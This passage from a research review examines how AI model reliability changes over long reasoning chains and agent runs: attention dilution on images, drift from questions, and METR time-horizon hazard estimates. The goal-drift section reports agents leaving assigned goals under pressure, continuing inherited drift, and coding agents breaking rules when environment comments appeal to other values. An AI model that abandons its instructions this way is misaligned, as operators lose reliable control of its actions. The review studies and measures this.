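The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two extra solutions per model. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. Most of the same researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, whose summary *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of the tasks in the institute's cybersecurity suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. Gains on that suite and elsewhere appear strongest where an agent can check its work, for example by running code.

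McFadyen and colleagues limited the reasoning in each call to the model to 16,000 tokens, so these budgets were spread across many calls, tool results and new submissions rather than one very long chain of thought. The software replaced old text with a summary when the context grew too long. In half the runs, the model also received feedback on whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points instead of 15.5. The results therefore show that long runs with checks and fresh attempts can be very productive, but they provide little evidence about the reliability of step 300 in an uninterrupted chain.

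### Repairs and damage

The same behaviour late in the chain could produce rising curves on hard tasks and falling ones on easy tasks. In the two-state chain, accuracy moves towards the same long-run level from either side. If further reasoning repairs 40% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, that level is 80%. A model that starts at 60% then rises to 70%, while one that starts at 98% falls to 89% because it has almost no wrong answers to repair, as in the question about the apple and the orange. The stable results on ordinary arithmetic suggest that models normally spoil almost no right answers on easy problems and that distractors make them spoil more.

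A curve of accuracy against reasoning length shows only the net effect of changes to the model's answers. Accuracy can stay flat because the answers stop changing, or because the model corrects some answers and makes an equal number of right ones wrong. To tell these apart, researchers can stop the same chain at several points, have the model answer at each one, and count the changes in both directions. Late steps would be less reliable if, on the same problems, the model changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones at later positions.

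McFadyen and colleagues' main curves count a run as successful once any of its submissions is correct, so they can't show later submissions making the answer worse. In a second analysis of the runs without feedback, they counted only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the models could run code, they kept their correct answers and scores didn't fall.

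## Measurements of drift away from the input

Input drift, in which later steps depend less on the input, is one proposed reason why further reasoning would spoil a right answer. Length-accuracy curves can't show whether drift is the cause. Researchers usually look for it by measuring attention, and many use questions about images because an image is easy to tell apart from the text a model writes about it.

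### What attention weights measure

A language model processes text in layers, each with several attention heads. When the model computes a new token, each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted average of the information stored at those tokens. An image also enters the model as tokens, and the image's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

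The share of attention that goes to the image falls as the model writes, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the image takes up 1,000 tokens, the question takes up 100, and an attention head gives every token the same weight. The image's share is 91% before the model starts writing, 48% after it has written 1,000 tokens and 9% after 10,000.

Real heads prefer some tokens to others. Wang, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Look at Where You Think*, separate this preference from the effect of the extra text. Their formula is equivalent to

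m / (1 − m) = a × (image tokens / text tokens)

where m is the image's share and a is how strongly the head prefers an average image token to an average text token. If a stays constant, doubling the amount of text halves the left-hand side.

They applied the formula to 2,144 chains by Qwen3.5-4B, a small reasoning model, and focused on four heads that pick out the relevant part of an image. Switching off these four heads reduced accuracy by 13.2 percentage points more than switching off four random ones. Wang and colleagues describe the decline in the image's share as close to pure dilution by the growing text. But *a* also fell, by about a quarter each time the text doubled in length. According to the formula, extra text accounts for about 70% of the decline in these heads, measured on a logarithmic scale, and a weaker preference for the image accounts for the other 30%. Across all 128 heads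 they studied, extra text accounts for nearly 90%.

Even when attention to the input really falls, the model may not have lost information. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) points out that some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of weight without carrying anything specific to the prompt. A later step can also get information about the input from earlier steps. If the model has written "the kite is blue", a later step can get the colour from that sentence and give the image no weight.

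Saliency measures influence more closely than attention weight alone. It multiplies each attention weight by how sensitive the model's prediction is to a small change in that weight, so a token with a large weight but no effect on the prediction has zero saliency. It still covers only one prediction at a time and misses a token's indirect influence through earlier sentences.

### Longer reasoning about images

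In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. All had 3 or 7 billion parameters. On five tests of perception, the reasoning models hallucinated more than the originals. They also gave less attention to the image.

The models in that comparison differed in training as well as in reasoning length, so Liu and colleagues also varied the length within each model. They capped the number of tokens, appended "Wait" to make the model continue, or steered its internal activations. To steer, they took the difference between the average activations in long and short chains and added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it wrote. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as chains got longer. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than perception questions did.

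The falling part of the curve is weak evidence of drift. The steered chains had at most about 600 tokens on reasoning tasks and 300 on perception tasks, which is very short for a reasoning model. Strong steering in either direction may also damage the output, and that alone would put the best result in the middle.

The attention maps don't quite fit the idea of drift away from the input either. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning, attention moved from the image to the user's instructions, which are also part of the input. If the generated text had simply diluted attention to the input, the shares going to the image and the instructions would both have fallen. The model seems to have changed which part of the input it relied on, at least in the examples they show.

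To compare models, Liu and colleagues built RH-Bench, with 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. They plot a model's reasoning accuracy against its perception accuracy at different lengths and take the area under the curve, which they call RH-AUC. Nine models scored between 0.46 and 0.63. A model scores higher if it keeps perceiving accurately at the lengths where it reasons well, but the score doesn't locate errors within a chain.

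### Removing the image partway through

If a model no longer uses an image, removing the image should not affect its answers. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*, using QVQ-72B-Preview and questions from MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures. They dropped the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer without the picture and called the rest MathVista-Hard. They then cut each reasoning chain at one of eight points, removed the image and let the model finish from its own text.

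Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, while removing it halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 43.1% to 40.9%. Later steps therefore depended less on the image, which meets the definition of input drift. Sun and colleagues call this visual forgetting and see it as a cause of hallucination.

But drift in this sense isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose the bakery question appeared only in a photograph. Once the model had copied out every number and what it had to find, removing the photograph would do no harm. We would therefore expect a small drop in performance after removal whether the model had lost the image's information or had already written down what it needed.

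Wang and colleagues' measurements support the notes explanation, at least for their model. The attention heads that pick out evidence did so mainly at the words where the chain stated a visual fact. At those words, the heads divided their attention between the relevant object and an equally large piece of background, with the object receiving about 77% of the combined weight in the first half of the chain and 72% in the second half. At the word that gave the final answer, the object received 50%, so the heads showed no preference. Late in the chain, the model was still reading the image when it had a new fact to state, but it had apparently finished reading by the time it gave the final answer.

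A model can take correct notes on its input and still answer incorrectly. In one example from *MM-OPD* (2026), a model listed the values it needed from a line chart (22, 25 and 39) but then calculated with 22, 28 and 55. It also gave more attention to the wrong values. Losing access to the chart wouldn't explain this mistake, and showing the chart again might not have prevented it.

A better test would change the image instead of removing it. If the chain hasn't yet mentioned the altered detail, a model that still uses the image should give the new answer. If the chain has already recorded the old detail, the result shows whether the model relies on its earlier text or the image. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) reports a related experiment on a system that copies selected parts of an image into its reasoning. Replacing those copies with parts from elsewhere in the same image cut accuracy on a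 counting task from 55.5% to 2.4%, although the original image remained in the input. Late steps can therefore depend heavily on visual content, but in this system they depended on the copies.

### Low attention and hallucinated words

In *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models, mainly LLaVA-1.5-7B, write long descriptions of photographs and checked whether each object mentioned was in the photograph. Hallucinated objects were concentrated late in the descriptions and were markedly more common among the 30% of tokens where the image's share of attention was lowest.

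Position could explain this link without low attention causing any errors. The image's share of attention falls with every word the model writes. Descriptions also tend to begin with the most obvious objects, so later ones are harder to identify. Late words would then have both lower attention to the image and more errors. Comparing real and hallucinated objects at the same position, and of similar prominence in the photograph, would show whether attention helps predict errors beyond those two factors.

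Li and colleagues also found that attention was more scattered across the image when the model named an object that wasn't there. Attention was concentrated on a computer when the model correctly named it, but spread widely when the model named a nonexistent potted plant. This is not very surprising, since the image contained no plant to attend to. Their method for reducing hallucinations makes attention more concentrated and carries over focus from earlier words. It outperformed the main alternatives, but because it makes both changes at once, its success doesn't show that fading attention caused the hallucinations.

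### Two ways to dilute visual evidence

Reasoning can also change the query a head uses. *GeoReason* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from competition between tokens for attention. The task is to outline an object in a satellite image, such as the building best suited to storing raw materials. The model reasons in words and then writes a special marker, and a second network turns the marker's internal representation into an outline. Extra text can take attention away from the image, and can also shift the marker's representation away from the features needed to draw the outline.

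To measure both effects, Fan and colleagues kept the first part of a finished piece of reasoning for each image and attached the same final answer. The table gives the results for their baseline model. Drift is the change in the marker's representation compared with no reasoning, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated.

| Reasoning kept | Attention on the image | Drift of the marker |
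|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9% | 0 |
| 25% | 22.1% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 21.4% | 0.190 |
| 75% | 22.0% | 0.210 |
| All | 20.0% | 0.208 |

Nearly all the drift appears in the first quarter of the reasoning, which looks more like the effect of having any reasoning at all than a gradual loss over a long chain. The responses were also short, averaging about 73 tokens. Some change in the marker is desirable, because the reasoning is supposed to identify the target. Fan and colleagues didn't report how good the outlines were at each length.

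In tests of GeoReason, leaving out the reasoning raised the baseline's average score from 72.8% to 74.6%, so reasoning did some harm. The full model also reasons, but it has an extra marker in the user's prompt, before the reasoning begins, and it scored 78.6%. Moving that marker into the answer reduced the score to 74.1%. A representation formed before the reasoning therefore seems to preserve information that a later one loses.

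### Putting the image back

If drift causes errors, restoring the input should prevent some of them. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tried this on three reasoning models. They first stopped chains at various points and asked for an immediate answer. On two tests that depend heavily on perception, accuracy peaked partway through the chain, then dropped by more than two points. When they classified one model's wrong answers, 55% came from misreading the image and 33% from faulty logic.

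They also report that in 32% of the misreadings, the model could have answered correctly if it had stopped earlier. This figure overstates the harm done by later reasoning, because they counted an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier stopping point. A model guessing on a multiple-choice question will often be right at one of several points.

Tian and colleagues then reinserted the image at four points in the chain, or added a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Both caused an immediate jump in attention to the image and reduced the loss of accuracy late in the chain. Repeating the image worked better and raised final accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning.

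This is causal evidence that a second look at the image helps, but restored attention may not be the reason. A token's internal representation depends only on what comes before it, so the model processes the first copy of the image before reading the question, but processes a repeated copy in light of the question and its reasoning so far. The second copy may therefore be more useful. The reminder sentence avoids this problem because it adds no new copy, and it helped less.

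To test whether the amount of attention mattered, Wang and colleagues raised the attention weights on the image in their four heads at every step, by just enough to offset the extra text. Accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 74.1% without the change. They then trained ten heads to attend more to the relevant object than to the background whenever the reasoning stated a fact about that object. That model scored 1.8 points higher than one trained the same way without the attention target, and its output was 20% shorter. The location of attention within the image seems to matter more than the total amount.

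Attention within the image also becomes less focused as a chain grows. In the four heads, the relevant region's share of visual attention fell from 53% in the first quarter of the chain to 40% in the last. The measure excludes text, so extra text can't directly cause this drop. But on two of the benchmarks, the heads' preference for the relevant region declined as much in chains that ended in right answers as in chains that ended in wrong ones, so the decline alone doesn't predict failure.

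The gains from larger remedies are harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues trained models to receive a compressed copy of the image again midway through their reasoning. The models beat the previous best average on five mathematical benchmarks by 3.4 points, but they were also trained on about 200,000 long reasoning chains, which could account for part of the improvement. *Remember-R1* (2026) trains a model specifically to keep using the image, but the image's share of attention still falls as the reasoning gets longer, as expected when attention is divided among more tokens.

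### Losing the question in text

A text-only model can drift away from the question in a similar way. In *Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured saliency between whole steps instead of single tokens, which makes long chains easier to compare. They compared chains that reached right and wrong answers to the same problems.

In the model's early layers, the failed chains drew mostly on the current step and its neighbours, and very little on the question, while successful chains still drew visibly on the question and several earlier steps. In the late layers, the influence of the reasoning on the final write-up weakened in both groups, but faster in the failed chains. These differences could be a result of failure as well as a cause, since a model that cannot make progress may just elaborate on its last sentence.

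Xu and colleagues therefore built StepFlow, which changes the model's internal processing as it writes. In the early layers, it sets a minimum for attention to the question while the model reasons, and to the reasoning while the model writes up the answer. In the late layers, it adds a small summary of the previous step to the start of the next one. StepFlow raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy from 54.9% to 66.7% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 72.6% to 74.5% on the 2024 AIME. Using the same extra computing power to generate longer chains improved accuracy much less.

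Only one of StepFlow's two parts restores the link to the input. The other, a summary of the previous step, strengthens the link to recent text rather than to the question. Xu and colleagues tested the parts separately on GPT-OSS-20B.

| Version | AIME 2025 | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62.0% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| Minimum attention to earlier material | 64.5% | 66.7% | 74.5% |
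| Summary of the previous step | 64.0% | 67.2% | 75.0% |
| Both | 69.2% | 70.3% | 79.5% |

The minimum for earlier material alone added 1.5 to 4.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the write-up stage, where the minimum applies to the reasoning rather than the question. Xu and colleagues sorted 60 of the failures that StepFlow corrected and attributed 38% to forgotten premises and 34% to intermediate results the model failed to carry forward. They call the causal link between the saliency patterns and the gains suggestive. A useful control would be to force the same amount of attention onto randomly chosen earlier text. If that helped just as much, it would show that the question has no special role.

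### Drift from instructions in long agent runs

An agent's instructions usually come at the beginning, and tens of thousands of tokens of actions and results may follow. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal, in a simulated investment fund. The agent had to minimise carbon emissions, for example, while news reports and emails urged it to pursue profit. In a harder version, it first had to pursue profit for up to 64 rounds and then return to reducing emissions.

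When models faced only pressure, stating the goal more forcefully nearly eliminated drift. Returning to the original goal after pursuing a temporary one was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether distance from the instructions caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case and barely increased with length, so neither distance nor the number of competing tokens explains most of it, though meaningless repetition may be unusually easy for a model to ignore. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. They conclude that agents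 tend to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, but call the evidence suggestive, partly because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. An agent that copies random strings also can't trade, which counts as maximum drift even if its goal hasn't changed.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed practically no drift over 30 rounds. Menon and colleagues then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction or failed to correct it fully, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across versions of the experiment. The instructions were equally far back in both tests, so the difference must come from what the history contained. This effect resembles self-conditioning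 in the running-sum task.

Some of the inherited drift came more from models not knowing what the goal required than from losing the goal. Many models put new money into the right investments but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. GPT-5-mini reliably sold them only when the instructions explicitly said that existing holdings counted as part of the budget.

A model can keep following one instruction in a conversation while following another less often. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with a requirement to include an incident number stayed at 100%. Both instructions shared the context with the same amount of other text, so dilution alone can't explain the difference. One possible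 reason is that each reply with an incident number gives the model another example to follow, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show that they are banned. Gemma 4 31B obeyed the ban throughout, so the decline doesn't occur in every model.

A model can violate an instruction without having lost track of it. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), coding agents broke rules more often when comments in their environment appealed to a value such as security or privacy. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect. The agents may have been weighing the instruction against the competing value.

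Reminders provide a more direct test. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift over several turns of conversation levelled off, and that repeating the goal reduced it. Unlike the reminders in the ledger task, which supplied a correct count that the model had lost, a repeated goal adds nothing new to the context. If it changes the model's behaviour, the original instruction was having too little effect.

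## Agent success on longer tasks and the rate of failure over time

Agents can fail on long tasks in ways other than losing track of an instruction, but most records of agent runs show only whether a run succeeded, not how or when it went wrong. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known summary of such records, the time horizon. Several researchers have since tried to use it to determine whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during a task.

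### What a time horizon measures

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it has a 50% chance of completing. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the agent takes or how many steps it needs. METR had people attempt the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts' durations, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the study. People failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting a wrong answer.

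METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports 50% horizons of two seconds for GPT-2, about two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), an essay by a METR employee, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The original study found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold per year. METR has since added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates current growth at about tenfold per year. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*,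 fitted the newer data using a different method from METR's and got 50% horizons of 11 hours for Opus 4.6 and 17 hours for GPT-5.2. In that fit, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is only a little over an hour. None of these figures covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

### A constant hazard, then a declining one

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, as with a radioactive isotope, and success on a task of length t is

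S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under Ord's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is therefore ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.322 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Across the AI models, Ord's formula fitted about as well as METR's, with one fewer parameter.

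Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. They were about 50% at 1.5 hours and still above 20% at 12 hours, where a constant hazard would give about 6%. People may be better at fixing their mistakes, or the curve may flatten because it combines people of differing ability.

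In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. At κ = 0.6, the hazard falls by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. The table shows how different values of κ would affect an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

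| Task length | κ = 1 | κ = 0.6 | κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate and concluded that agents' hazard rates systematically decline. Ord based this on the Weibull shape parameter κ, which indicates a declining hazard rate when it is below 1 and was significantly below 1 for every model. But METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and the two give very different estimates for very reliable performance. The 99% horizon is 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under METR's curve, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

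### Why the curve can't show the hazard within a task

METR's curve takes its value at one hour from one set of tasks and its value at four hours from another, whereas a survival curve for patients follows the same people over time. When an agent fails a four-hour task, nobody records how far in it went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore make the curve flatten even if no task's own hazard declines, just as pooling easy and hard problems does for chains of thought. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

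Let k be the Weibull shape within a single task, as opposed to κ, the shape fitted to the whole curve. Zhao shows that if tasks can differ in difficulty in any way, METR's curve with steepness β could come from tasks with any k equal to or above β. A curve with β = 0.8 is equally compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). Testing more tasks wouldn't distinguish these cases, because all three produce exactly the same curve.

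A Weibull fit with κ below 1 is also weak support for a declining hazard. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards but varied difficulty, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the leading models. We should therefore expect a κ below 1 even with constant hazards if some tasks are harder than others. The curve is informative only when it is steep, since a β above 1 requires a k above 1.

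### What repeated runs add

METR ran most tasks several times with each model. These repeated runs help distinguish two cases that look the same on the curve: a model could have a 50% chance on every four-hour task, or it could always solve half of them and never solve the rest. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. METR's data are shifted toward the second case. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% predicted under independence.

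To get from agreement to the hazard, give each task a difficulty Z and write the chance that one run succeeds as

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Two independent runs of that task both succeed with probability

p² = exp(−2Z × (t/s)^k) = exp(−Z × (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k)

The chance of succeeding in both of two runs at a task equals the chance of succeeding once on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every value of the difficulty Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks. On a scale where each unit doubles the task length, the curve for two joint successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. Measuring the shift gives k without any assumption about how difficulty varies among tasks of the same length.

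The table applies this to a model with β = 0.8 and tasks at its 50% horizon.

| k within each task | Two runs are like one run of a task | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times as long | 33% |
| 1 | 2 times as long | 36% |
| 2 | 1.4 times as long | 43% |
| 4 | 1.2 times as long | 47% |

High agreement between runs points to a rising hazard because it means that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty, which flattens the overall curve. If the curve is still as steep as METR's, success on tasks of any given difficulty must fall even more steeply with length. The differences in the last column are small, though, so the estimate needs many runs and is sensitive to anything else that makes runs agree.

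### What METR's data show

Zhao applied the method to METR's two public releases, an older one with 170 tasks and a newer one with 228, which share 155 tasks. Runs launched together might agree because they shared the same computer problems, so the most careful analysis uses only pairs of runs from different batches. The table shows estimates of 1/k, with 95% intervals, for every model with a horizon of at least 100 minutes and enough such pairs. A value below 1 means a rising hazard.

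| Model | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20–0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17–0.76) | 0.46 (0.21–0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12–0.54) | 0.45 (0.23–0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16–0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03–0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37–1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27–0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28–1.05) |

All five intervals from the older data lie below 1, which is evidence against a constant or declining hazard. The single-run curves for o3 and GPT-5 had already suggested this, since their estimated β was above 1. In the newer data, three of five intervals lie below 1. No interval for any model in Zhao's main analyses lies entirely above 1, so the repeated runs do not support a declining hazard.

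A simpler comparison by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao also cites, is consistent with this. On average, the horizon at which four runs out of four succeed was about 2.3 times shorter than the single-run horizon in the older data and 2.4 times shorter in the newer data. A constant hazard would make it four times shorter. In Zhao's model, these ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6.

The newer data are less convincing because the result depends on where the task lengths came from. METR timed people on some tasks and estimated the length of others. Using all pairs of runs, Zhao found intervals below 1 for nine of ten leading models, but for none of the ten when the analysis included only the timed tasks. Part of the difference arises because using less data widens the intervals, but the median estimate also changed. Across all eligible models, it was 0.66 for the full set, 0.78 for tasks with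 measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated ones. The full set's median is lower than that of either part, so combining the two kinds of task may have produced some of the apparent rise, although the three medians cover slightly different sets of models.

The method also needs several assumptions that these data can't confirm:

- Runs of the same task must be independent. If the true 1/k were 0.5, a correlation of only 0.1 between runs would lower the estimate to 0.37. Using different batches removes correlation within a batch, but not problems that affect all batches. Overturning the result for a leading model would take a much larger correlation, at least 0.57 in the older data and 0.26 in the newer.
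- The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks.
- METR must not have repeated long, hard tasks more or less often than long, easy ones.
- The overall curve must have METR's formula, at least approximately.

Random errors in the human times would probably make 1/k look too large, which would work against the result. Zhao also treats each model's interval separately, but all the models attempted largely the same tasks, so five intervals below 1 are weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be.

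### Compounding errors or harder tasks

Even if k is above 1, agents may not become less reliable as they work. Zhao gives two readings. If a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for three more hours, the hazard rises during the task, as it would if errors compounded. But a four-hour task may instead require a harder idea or rarer knowledge from the first minute. Difficulty for the agent then grows faster than human working time, and the hazard within a run could be flat. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data fit both readings.

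The size of the estimates suggests that harder tasks are at least part of the explanation. With a Weibull shape k, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(k−1) each time the elapsed time doubles. In the older data, the estimates of k range from 2.3 to 4.1, which implies a 2.5-fold to almost ninefold rise per doubling. The linear rise that Guo, Wu and Yiu proposed for their sorting puzzles would at most double the hazard. However, all five intervals include k = 2, which also gives a doubling, so this argument is only suggestive.

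A direct test would run an agent many times on each of several nested versions of one task, such as the first hour, the first two hours and all of a four-hour project. Inserting errors into some runs could then separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of later work.

### Human time and the agent's own steps

The agent study by Khanal and colleagues shows that the time a person needs for a task is only loosely related to what an agent has to do to complete it. They divided their tasks equally among three kinds of work and four ranges of human working time. They recorded success and a partial score, which is the weighted share of subtasks that the agent completed.

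| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |
| Partial score, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial score, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial score, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores for document work hardly changed as tasks got longer, whereas a constant hazard per human minute would make scores fall for all three kinds of work. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, because an agent can load a file in one step while a person has to read every page. A software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The number of actions therefore explains the difference between these two kinds of work better than human time does.

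Khanal and colleagues also report that the share of attempts in which the agent failed before completing the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest for GLM-4.5 Air, and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They see this as a sign that agents persist in their errors. It fits better with the reading that longer tasks are harder, because an agent that hasn't finished the first subtask has had little time to accumulate mistakes. The first subtask was also meant to be the easiest. The maze and Tower of Hanoi results were similar, with errors coming earlier in longer problems.

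Khanal and colleagues have weaker evidence for late collapse. They define a meltdown as the point where an agent's tool use becomes disorganised, which they detect when the entropy of its last five tool calls exceeds 1.711 bits and is rising. DeepSeek V3 passed this threshold in 4% of the shortest tasks and 19% of the longest, typically around step 17. But five calls can exceed the threshold only if they include at least four different tools. The test would therefore flag an agent that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, but not one that repeats the same failed command. This probably explains why two of the best models had the most meltdowns, which Khanal and colleagues call a paradox.

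Lower success rates can explain the finding that the best models' results vary more on long tasks. If a model succeeds with probability p, the variance of the outcome is p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 1. DeepSeek V3 succeeded on 93% of tasks up to 30 minutes and 83% of longer ones. This drop alone would multiply the variance by about 2.2, and the measured increase was a factor of 2.5.

Forgetting doesn't seem to have been the main problem either. Khanal and colleagues gave each agent a notepad whose contents it saw at every step. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the notepad improved no model's partial score, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's by 0.14. But writing notes used up steps and context, and the software stopped any run that exceeded 120,000 input tokens. A form of memory that used less of both might have done better.

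### How agents fail as tasks grow

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, came closer to observing the same task at several lengths. They lengthened tasks that agents could already do, either by inserting steps the agent couldn't skip or by joining several tasks together. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. In all four settings, success stayed fairly high for the shortest versions and then dropped sharply.

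In the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success fell from 92.6% to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks got longer. This drop is much larger than compounding failures would cause, since even four subtasks with 92.6% success each would all succeed 74% of the time. But the model wrote its whole plan before the robot moved, so the results of earlier actions can't have accumulated in its context. Longer plans must have been harder in some other way, perhaps because the model had to anticipate where each object would end up. For the websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues chose starting tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, which would exaggerate the first drop.

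To find out why runs failed, they had a language model sort the failures into seven types:

- a change in the environment, or a failure to notice one
- an unclear or misunderstood instruction
- a false assumption
- a planning error
- forgetting a constraint that is still in the context
- building on an earlier mistake
- losing information that no longer fits in memory

In one trace, an agent added detergent to a shopper's wish list and confirmed that it was there. It then read the total of a cancelled order, as instructed, and decided that it still had to add detergent. The agent had taken only a few steps, so this kind of failure can happen in a short run.

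Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their main chart pools tasks of all lengths within each setting, so it can show that these failures are common but not that their share grows with length. One failure can also have several labels, and the judge assigned them after seeing how the run ended. On 40 traces, the judge agreed with a human annotator more closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement) than two human experts agreed with each other (0.61). This agreement shows that annotators can apply the labels consistently, but it does not show that the labelled event caused the failure.

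The falling scores of current models on *ExeWorldBench* are harder to interpret, because its stages are parts of a machine rather than steps in an agent's work. One stage might be a ramp that releases a ball onto a row of dominoes, and the model writes one program for the whole machine. The judge scores each stage and averages the scores. If the ball misses the dominoes, the stages after them will probably score badly too, even if the model designed them well. This may be why, in a version that specified only the goal, models without a coding agent met the requirements for the initial state more reliably than those for later behaviour.

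On machines with 4 to 13 stages, GPT-6 Astra scored 5.25 out of 10 with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 2.47 without it. Codex with GPT-6 Astra assembled the reference animations for that task, which may have given that pairing an advantage. Even so, a horizon measured for a model alone may be a poor guide to how the same model performs in a good coding agent.

### A test against matched short tasks

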